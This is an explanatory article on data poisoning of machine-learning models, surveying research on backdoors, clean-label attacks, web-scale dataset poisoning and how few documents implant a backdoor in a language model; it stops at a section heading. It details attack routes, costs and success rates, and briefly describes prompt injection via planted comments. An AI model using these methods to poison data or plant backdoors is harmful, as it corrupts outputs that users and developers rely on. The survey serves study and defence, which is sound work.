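# Data poisoning: how manipulated data produces false outputs and how often models notice

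## What data poisoning is and where it enters

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that an AI system learns from or works with, to make its outputs wrong in a way that suits the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the field back to two cases. In 2006, researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms by feeding it fake network traffic. In 2008, others trained a spam filter on spam full of words common in ordinary mail, which made it block legitimate messages. Developers now train models on larger amounts of data, including text and images from the open web, where anyone can publish, and then connect the finished models to the web to fetch more.

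### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets them. The model receives an example and produces an output, a loss function measures how far that output lies from the answer recorded in the example, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Over $n$ examples, training searches for

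$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the recorded answer, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. For a language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text and $y_i$ is the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The formula contains no term for truth. False sentences enter the sum under the same rule as true ones, and whoever controls some of the pairs has a hand in what the parameters come to fit.

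Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text, most of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is shorter and adjusts the same parameters on a much smaller set of selected examples, such as answers that people have written to typical requests. Many developers add a further stage in which people compare outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer.

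Each training stage is vulnerable in a different way. A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read in full, so poisoned text can go unnoticed. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, but developers often collect them from many contributors, any of whom might be hostile. Companies also fine-tune models that others pretrained, and they inherit any effects of poisoning from that earlier training.

Training-set poisoning is corruption that acts through training and so changes the model's parameters. The result is called a poisoned model, and a model trained without the corrupted data is called a clean model. Editing the parameters directly is a separate attack, which the literature calls model poisoning. Researchers report the amount of poisoned data either as a poisoning rate, which is its share of all training data, or as an absolute number of examples. The difference matters when a corpus runs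 to millions of documents. Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, an explainer for general readers, cites a joint British and Anthropic study in which as few as 250 malicious files were enough to poison a model. Researchers usually measure the effect by the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the attacker's intended output appears.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers only want the system to fail, as in the 2008 attack on the spam filter. NIST calls this availability poisoning. Damage on that scale is easy to detect because the developer's ordinary accuracy figures drop.

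An attacker who wants one specific error is more likely to go unnoticed. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few inputs, such as a malicious file that the attacker wants a virus scanner to let through, and barely affects performance on other inputs. A test on a general sample will probably not include the affected inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

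A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In BadNets, the first attack of this kind, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Mirjalili gives an example of a language model that answers questions about a certain public figure normally, but responds with an insult when the question ends with a rare made-up word, so only someone who knows the word can trigger the insult on purpose.

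Poisoning can also make a model repeat a false claim without any trigger. In another of Mirjalili's examples, an attacker fills free web pages with the claim that eating lettuce cures cancer and waits for a developer to scrape them. If the attack works, anyone who asks about cancer treatment may get the false answer. That makes the attack worse for the public than a backdoor, but also easier to expose, since a tester who thinks to ask about lettuce will find it. None of NIST's three categories specifically covers this aim. The closest is targeted poisoning, but here the target is a whole topic instead of a few inputs.

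### The same false table, learned or handed over

Someone could alter the deaths column in a table of drug trial results so that a useless drug appears to save lives.

The table might also enter a training corpus, along with pages that repeat its conclusion. If the model learns the falsehood during training, its parameters change, and a patient who asks about the drug a year later gets a wrong answer. The table appears nowhere in that conversation, so the patient has nothing to check. Deleting the original file from the web does not fix this, because the model no longer depends on the file.

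A scientist might instead give the altered table to an unpoisoned model and ask whether the drug works. The model can do the statistics correctly and still conclude that the drug works, because in the altered data it does. The model's parameters don't change, so it can reach the right answer in a new session with an unaltered table. Any evidence of tampering, such as death rates that no other trial has found or figures too evenly spread to be real, is in the model's input throughout the session.

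*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) studies a version of the second case called indirect data poisoning. The attacker alters an existing dataset and publishes the result in an open repository, where a research agent (an AI system that searches for data, runs analyses and writes up findings with little human direction) may later find it. The attacker never touches the model or its training data, and the scientist who runs the agent is honest. In 450 trials with unaltered models, the agents reported the poisoned finding without any caveat in 49.56% of runs and flagged the manipulation in 6%. These percentages measure how well the models judge the data they find. They don't measure how often a poisoned model gives false answers, or whether it would notice that it does.

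Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker hides a command in a web page or document that a language model will read. This can work because the model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text. In the drug example, an attacker could leave the numbers accurate and add a comment in the margin telling any AI system to recommend the drug. A filter that strips instructions out of outside documents, one of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list, would not stop the falsified table, because the table contains no instructions.

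The border between data poisoning and prompt injection is not always clear. Gyevnár and colleagues accompany their altered datasets with misleading descriptions, which steer an agent through false claims about the data rather than commands. NIST's taxonomy classifies some attacks that plant documents in a searchable knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. A useful test for data poisoning is whether the attack would still work on a model that reliably ignored every instruction in its data, as a falsified table would.

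### Four things called detection

Writers on poisoning use "detection" for at least four different events, and a success rate for one says very little about the others.

1. A filter flags corrupted data before training. Such filters mostly look for examples that differ from their neighbours. An early method drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filtering works better when the poison makes up a relatively large part of the data and less well against stealthy attacks.
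2. An inspector finds a fault in the trained model. One approach searches for a small pattern that reliably flips the model's output, which would be the trigger of a backdoor. Another trains a second model to tell backdoored models from clean ones, at the price of training thousands of practice models first.
3. A poisoned model reports its own altered behaviour. Mirjalili compares poisoning to slipping rigged flashcards into a student's pile, after which the student answers wrongly and thinks the answers are right. The comparison assumes that the model cannot tell. Whether it can is a matter for experiment.
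4. A model flags a dataset that it is analysing. The 6% figure belongs here.

Any of these detectors can also flag clean data or clean models by mistake. The false positive rate is the share of clean data or models that a detector flags. A detection rate means little without it, because a filter that rejects everything catches all the poison. On a dataset of 400 million images, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard about four million good ones.

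### How an outsider reaches a training corpus

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider with little money and no inside access could do so.

The first attack uses expired web domains. Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing copies of the images. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, where the content may have changed since the list was published. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at the old address, and every later download will collect the replacement. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher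 and the user see different content at the same address.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that, at July 2023 rates, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, would have cost $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Even new datasets are vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains expired during that time, so on the day it was released, an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of its images by buying domains for less than $1,000 in total. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, though their own server returned only an error message.

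To test whether a few manipulated pictures could affect a trained model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on the result. Because someone who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions, they chose images whose captions already suited the attack and whose domains were for sale. The replaced images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, which aimed to make a safety filter label a harmless picture as indecent, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases.

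The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The publisher lists each image's hash next to its address, and the user's software discards any download that does not match. After the researchers warned them, the publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still lacked hashes when the researchers revised it.

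Fingerprints stop this attack completely, but they also reject many harmless images because websites often resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched, so enforcing the check would discard well over half of the surviving images. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match one. No fingerprint helps if the content was already false when the publisher first recorded it.

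The second way in is through Wikipedia, and it depends on timing. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will rarely reach a training set. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule, and the snapshot process worked through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who could estimate when it would reach a given article could make an edit shortly before, leaving volunteers little time to revert it. Volunteers may well remove the falsehood from the live site an hour later, but it remains in the snapshot.

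Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of public edit records, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. The estimate is conservative about timing, since they counted only one attempt per article and assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the snapshot time was uncertain. But they left out the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from vandalising hundreds of thousands of pages, and they do not expect such rates in practice. Those limits would hardly affect an attacker targeting a single article, such as one on a drug. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

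The researchers proposed two defenses against this: visiting the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators make corrections. They estimated that a day's delay would let volunteers catch 90% of malicious edits, up from the 50% they catch within five minutes. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that it changed the procedure. Neither defense works for general web crawls, which supply much of the text for language models, because they have no original copy that everyone trusts and no moderators to review changes.

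Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed since publication. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M. The search covered only the period up to August 2022. The original LAION-400M images no longer existed, so the search there relied on a similarity measure that could miss a subtle alteration. The results are decent evidence that nobody had bought up domains on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that no careful attacker had pursued a single target.

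The documented attacks were easier to carry out. Vassilev and colleagues list three, all against systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them, so nobody had to buy a domain or time an edit. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers sent Gmail's filter millions of messages meant to retrain it. Someone submitted doctored variants of a ransomware program to the VirusTotal scanning service until it misclassified the whole ransomware family.

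## How a few altered examples change what a model learns

The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter relied on sending millions of messages, but many attackers would control far less of the data. Attackers who can manipulate only a few examples, such as the 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues replaced in a dataset of 400 million, have to work out which ones would do the most damage.

Researchers write this as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poison, and $A$ a score for how well the finished model serves the attacker:

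$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; A\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,\,y)\, \in\, D \cup P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

The part on the right is ordinary training, which an honest developer runs on the clean and poisoned data together. The part on the left is the attacker's search for the poison that gives the highest score. $\mathcal{C}$ stands for the attacker's limits, such as how many examples they can insert and how odd each one may look. In an availability attack, $A$ could be the model's average loss on ordinary inputs. In a targeted attack, it could be the probability that the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants on one chosen input.

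The attacker never sets the parameters directly. They choose data, and for every candidate $P$ they have to predict where training will end up.

### A line through 1,000 points

With a single parameter, anyone can solve the problem by hand. Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, to 1,000 points by least squares. The best slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2$. If both sums equal 1,000, the slope is 1. An attacker who wants a negative slope adds eleven points at $(10, -10)$, each of which adds 100 to the lower sum and takes 100 from the upper one:

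$$\theta^* = \frac{1000 - 1100}{1000 + 1100} = \frac{-100}{2100} \approx -0.05$$

The poisoned points make up only about 1.1% of the data, but they reverse the finding because they lie far from the clean points. The clean points have an average $x^2$ of 1, while each poisoned point has an $x^2$ of 100.

The analyst might respond with a filter that removes every point with $|x|$ above 3. If all the clean points lie inside that range, the filter removes the eleven poisoned points and nothing else. But an attacker who knows about the filter can get past it by using $(3, -3)$ instead. Each of these points takes only 9 from the upper sum, so 111 of them leave it at 1 and the 112th turns it negative. The attack now needs about ten times as many points, but it still works. Whether the filter is enough depends on how many points the attacker can insert, and the same is true of filters on large text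 corpora.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) solved the nested problem for a real classifier, the support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a gap as it can. The researchers trained it on 100 images of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s. To make a poisoned image, they copied an image, gave it the wrong label and changed its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors on a separate sample, recomputing the classifier after each step. In the runs they present, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the wrong label, so the increase came from the changed pixels.

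As with the line, the attacker could do more damage by moving the poisoned point farther away. With the simplest version of the classifier, the error could keep growing as the point moved, so Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far it could go. They also let their attacker see the full training set, which they admit is generally unrealistic.

### Estimating an example's effect without retraining

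Recomputing a small classifier after every step is quick. Retraining a large network for every candidate image would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that needs only one trained model. The influence function estimates how a training example $z$ affects the loss at a test point $z_{\text{test}}$:

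$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat{\theta})$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the trained model's parameters, and $\ell(z, \hat{\theta})$ is its loss on $z$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around $\hat{\theta}$. The $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication yields a single number.

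The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$, hence the minus sign. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives the size of the change in each direction, which is large where the other training data barely constrain the parameters and small where they constrain them tightly. Multiplying by the gradient at the test point then gives the change in test loss. A positive result means that $z$ makes the prediction worse. Since the result is a rate per unit of weight, adding one copy of $z$ to $n$ examples changes the test loss by about $1/n$ times this amount.

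For the fitted line, with half the squared error as the loss, the approximation predicts that adding one point at $(10, -10)$ will lower the slope by 0.20, close to the actual fall of 0.18. For eleven such points, it predicts a fall of 2.2, but the actual fall is 1.05. The prediction is too large because the added points more than double the curvature, which the formula treats as fixed.

A defender can use the same method to estimate how the model would change without some suspicious points, but the method then underestimates the change instead of overestimating it. Starting from the poisoned line, it predicts that deleting all eleven points would raise the slope by 0.50, less than half the true rise of 1.05. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions also tend to underestimate the effect of removals on real datasets, especially when the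 number of parameters is close to or above the number of examples. This happened even with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. They also constructed poison that a detector based on influence functions would miss but one using their corrected formula would catch.

Koh and Liang turned the formula into an attack by computing which small changes to a training picture would most increase the loss on a chosen test picture. They retrained the last layer of a pretrained image network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, after which it classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of these 591, they looked for an invisible change to a single training picture that would flip the network's answer, and they found one for 335 of them, or 57%. Altering two training pictures flipped 77% of the answers, and altering ten flipped all but one.

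Retraining only the last layer made the mathematics easier. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which holds for a last layer trained on its own. When every layer of a deep network trains, the loss surface has many valleys, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of one. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, so $H^{-1}$ may not exist or may move the parameters the wrong way. Koh and Liang added a small constant to the curvature to deal with this. The predicted effects then had a correlation of 0.86 with the true ones, but in a network with only 2,616 parameters.

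*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), which tested larger networks, reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and considered the reason for the failure still unclear. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls influence-based poisoning of deep networks an open challenge. This limits one way of finding effective poisoned examples, but deep networks are still vulnerable because attackers have other methods.

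### Wrong labels, correct labels and triggers

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker leaves the input alone and changes its recorded answer, or label. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that most increase a classifier's errors. An attacker with a single target can instead add the target picture to the training data with a wrong label, which the network may memorise. Both attacks require influence over the labels, and a person can find the poison by comparing the pictures with their labels.

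Clean-label attacks avoid both problems by subtly altering the input while leaving the label correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a technique called feature collision. An image network converts a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer uses these to assign a class. The attacker searches for a picture that still looks like a frog to a person but has almost the same features as one particular photograph of an airplane. A human labeller correctly marks it as a frog. When the last layer is next trained, its boundary shifts to put this picture among the frogs, and the network then classifies the airplane as a frog too because its features are so similar.

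On Koh and Liang's task of telling dogs from fish, one poisoned picture made the network misclassify its target in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The network's accuracy on its test pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% success elsewhere, because this network had more adjustable weights in its last layer (2,048) than training pictures (1,801) and could therefore fit every picture, including the poisoned one.

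A single poisoned picture failed when the researchers retrained all the layers of a small network. The earlier layers adjusted until the poisoned frog had ordinary frog features again, and the target airplane still had airplane features. To overcome this, the researchers used about 50 poisoned pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This worked about 60% of the time in a test that aimed to get a bird classified as a dog.

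Backdoor attacks usually change both the input and the label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays another company to train a network and then checks its accuracy on private test images. In their first experiment, the dishonest trainer added a trigger, a single bright pixel in the corner, to some images of handwritten digits and gave them false labels. The network's error rate on normal digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's. In a version where each false label was the next digit, the network misread more than 99% of the digits with the trigger.

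The researchers repeated the attack on a network that recognises American road signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the network made the same mistake with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on normal signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. Checking accuracy for each type of sign might have raised suspicion in one case, because accuracy on normal speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb.

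The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network's final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of normal signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network built from a clean original classified 72.7% of normal signs and 70.2% of those with the trigger correctly.

Ordinary accuracy can stay high in targeted and backdoor attacks because test sets rarely contain the affected inputs, and one wrong answer in 1,099 lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The model must also be able to change a few outputs without changing the rest. A line has only one slope, so an attacker who changes one prediction changes all of them, and the analyst's other results would soon look wrong. A large network has enough parameters to treat one picture or one sticker differently and leave its other outputs almost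 unchanged. Koh and Liang saw this in their own attack, which moved the model in directions where the clean training data varied little and so did little to constrain it.

### From the demonstration to realistic training

The early demonstrations assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network and its parameters, and the attacker in *BadNets* ran the whole training process. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) tried to make poisoned pictures that would also work on networks the attacker had never seen. Zhu's convex polytope attack surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned pictures.

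Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how much such help mattered. They rebuilt four attacks in roughly their original settings, then tried them on networks trained from random starting parameters. For this second test they used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the training set. The two backdoor attacks in the comparison are later versions that hide the trigger in the training images.

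| Attack | Success in the original setting | Success when training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.67% |

The second test also allowed smaller changes to the pictures and used randomly chosen targets, so training from scratch does not explain the whole drop. Changing one condition at a time showed that the attacks were fragile. Developers routinely crop and flip training pictures at random so that a network learns to ignore such differences. With this practice and a common training algorithm, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of the convex polytope to 19%. Mirroring the target picture reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, which is a problem for an attacker who wants a camera to misread a real object from any angle.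 Some of the poison was also easy to see, although it was meant to be subtle. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a picture of a cat that the original version of feature collision had distorted beyond recognition.

One attack did much better. Solving the nested problem exactly for a deep network would mean working backwards through every step of training, which is not feasible. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated it by looking only a few steps ahead, and this produced the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. But the calculation was very expensive. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper approximation, called gradient matching. Training follows gradients, so they looked for $P$ small changes $\Delta_i$ to correctly labelled pictures that would produce nearly the same gradient as the target picture $x^t$ with the attacker's false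 label $y^{\text{adv}}$:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell\big(f_\theta(x^t),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

If the gradient of the loss on the poisoned pictures points the same way as the gradient that moves the model toward the attacker's answer for the target, each step that lowers that loss also brings the model closer to that answer, although the target never appears in the training set. Geiping and colleagues matched only the direction of the gradients, and only for one trained clean model. The match is not guaranteed to last while a new model trains, but in the network they monitored, it lasted long enough to change the answer.

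On ImageNet, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials. It altered 0.05% of the training pictures, or more than 500, and changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trials covered ten targets, each tested on eight newly trained networks. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, but the researchers estimated that *MetaPoison* would need more than 500 days. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added gradient matching to their from-scratch CIFAR-10 test, it succeeded 26% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the best attack in the table.

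An attacker can also prepare for the random cropping and flipping that weakened the older methods. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, these changes cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. The success rate rose to 91% when Geiping and colleagues applied the same kinds of changes while preparing the poison. So low success against a routine training practice may only mean that nobody has yet designed the poison for that practice.

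An unfamiliar type of network was a bigger obstacle. When Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 comparison themselves, poison prepared on one type of network worked 45% of the time on that type, 36% on a similar one and 8% on a third with a different design. Preparing the poison on all three types raised the success rate on the third to 35%, but an attacker would have to guess which designs a developer might use. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to a Google service that trains models without revealing their design. The attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs, but was its first guess in only one.

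Researchers still use these attacks to test defences, including *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data that was tested on both feature collision and gradient matching. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that average success rates can mislead because some targets are much easier to attack than others. Shafahi and colleagues had already seen this when their attacks succeeded on 70% of the airplane images their network was least sure of, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

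The poisoning rate does not reliably predict whether an attack will succeed. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed with no consistent trend. An attack that works by poisoning 1% of a small dataset may need a larger or smaller share of a large one.

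## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Early studies of poisoning in large language models measured an attacker's strength as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They argued that this was feasible because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus from which they drew their data. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia before a snapshot, which would amount to about 0.27% of the whole corpus.

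Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then turned each into a chatbot using clean data. They tested three backdoors. One made the model answer in gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, which may be confidential, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and taught the model to favour certain products or false facts. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, every attack except the harmful-request backdoor had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and it still clearly worked at a rate of 0.001%.

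But all these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of ten also cut the number of poisoned documents by a factor of ten. The experiments therefore could not show whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the number. The difference matters because developers usually train larger models on more text. Attackers have to plant more documents as models grow if an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, but not if it needs a fixed number, in which case a bigger corpus gives them more places to plant the same number of documents.

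### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the joint British and Anthropic study that Mirjalili cites. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, which made 72 models.

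The backdoor was the gibberish attack from the earlier study. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data.

To measure whether a model produced gibberish, they used perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

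Here $p$ is the probability that the language model assigns to each token $x_i$ given the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose, because much of it is predictable, and high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

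The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table compares that total with the 0.1% of tokens that Zhang and colleagues had assumed. The last column shows how many poisoned documents of average length would make up that 0.1%.

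| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The backdoor also appeared in each run after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. The runs with 500 poisoned documents agreed most closely.

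Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern when measured in tokens. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In the later experiments, the attack worked with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000, the length of 100 documents. The comparison is rough because the two teams used documents of different lengths and Zhang's team tested its models after fine-tuning.

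The larger models in the table had more parameters as well as more clean data, so the table alone does not prove that the amount of clean data is irrelevant. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could make up for the poison being more diluted. The extra runs with the two smaller models partly address this by varying the amount of clean data fourfold for each model while keeping its size fixed. The attack worked about equally well throughout, but fourfold is much less than the more than twentyfold difference between the smallest and largest models in the table.

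### Why the number can matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published saved copies from different stages of its training, and the researchers resumed training from the halfway point with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and reaching a given number took longer at lower poisoning rates.

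The researchers also tested copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and near the end. They trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and after four batches the backdoor worked well in all three. The copy from near the end had seen about four times as much clean text as the earliest one, but this did not protect it.

The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each batch. Each training step averages the gradients from one batch of examples and then changes the parameters once. Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples, so the model sees 1,024 poisoned examples in two steps if half of each batch is poisoned, but in ten steps if a tenth is.

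Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Extra poisoned examples in the same batch strengthen the average gradient, but they all contribute to a single step, so the model cannot build on one change before making the next. This would help explain why the size of the corpus matters so little. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a huge corpus, almost every one falls in a different batch, so the model takes about 250 steps that include some poison, however much clean text separates them.

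The number of steps is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model needed slightly fewer steps when the poison was denser. In the other test, four fully poisoned batches were enough, and they contained about 4,000 examples. The researchers present their idea as a hypothesis and leave it for further study.

It may matter just as much that clean data rarely contains the trigger. A model learns what follows a phrase from the texts that contain it, and nearly every text containing a rare trigger is poisoned. Adding a billion clean documents does not change that unless some of them include the trigger. The attacker can therefore choose how the model responds to the trigger, much as in Koh and Liang's attack. An attacker who wants to damage the model's ordinary output does not have this freedom, because clean text also shapes that output and counteracts the poison.

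The poisoning rate does matter for that kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining data and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose compared with a matched clean model:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

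$C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the clean model sits at the lowest point of its loss, where the curve is flat, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so $a$ should be 2. The fitted values of $a$ were not whole numbers, though. Halder and colleagues propose that this happens when rare examples or directions have an outsized effect on what the model learns. They prove that a simplified model can behave this way, but the explanation is still a hypothesis for real language models.

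Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies and tested no triggers, so their results limit the scope of the 250-document finding but don't contradict it. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything still has to consider the size of the corpus.

### Fine-tuning follows the same pattern

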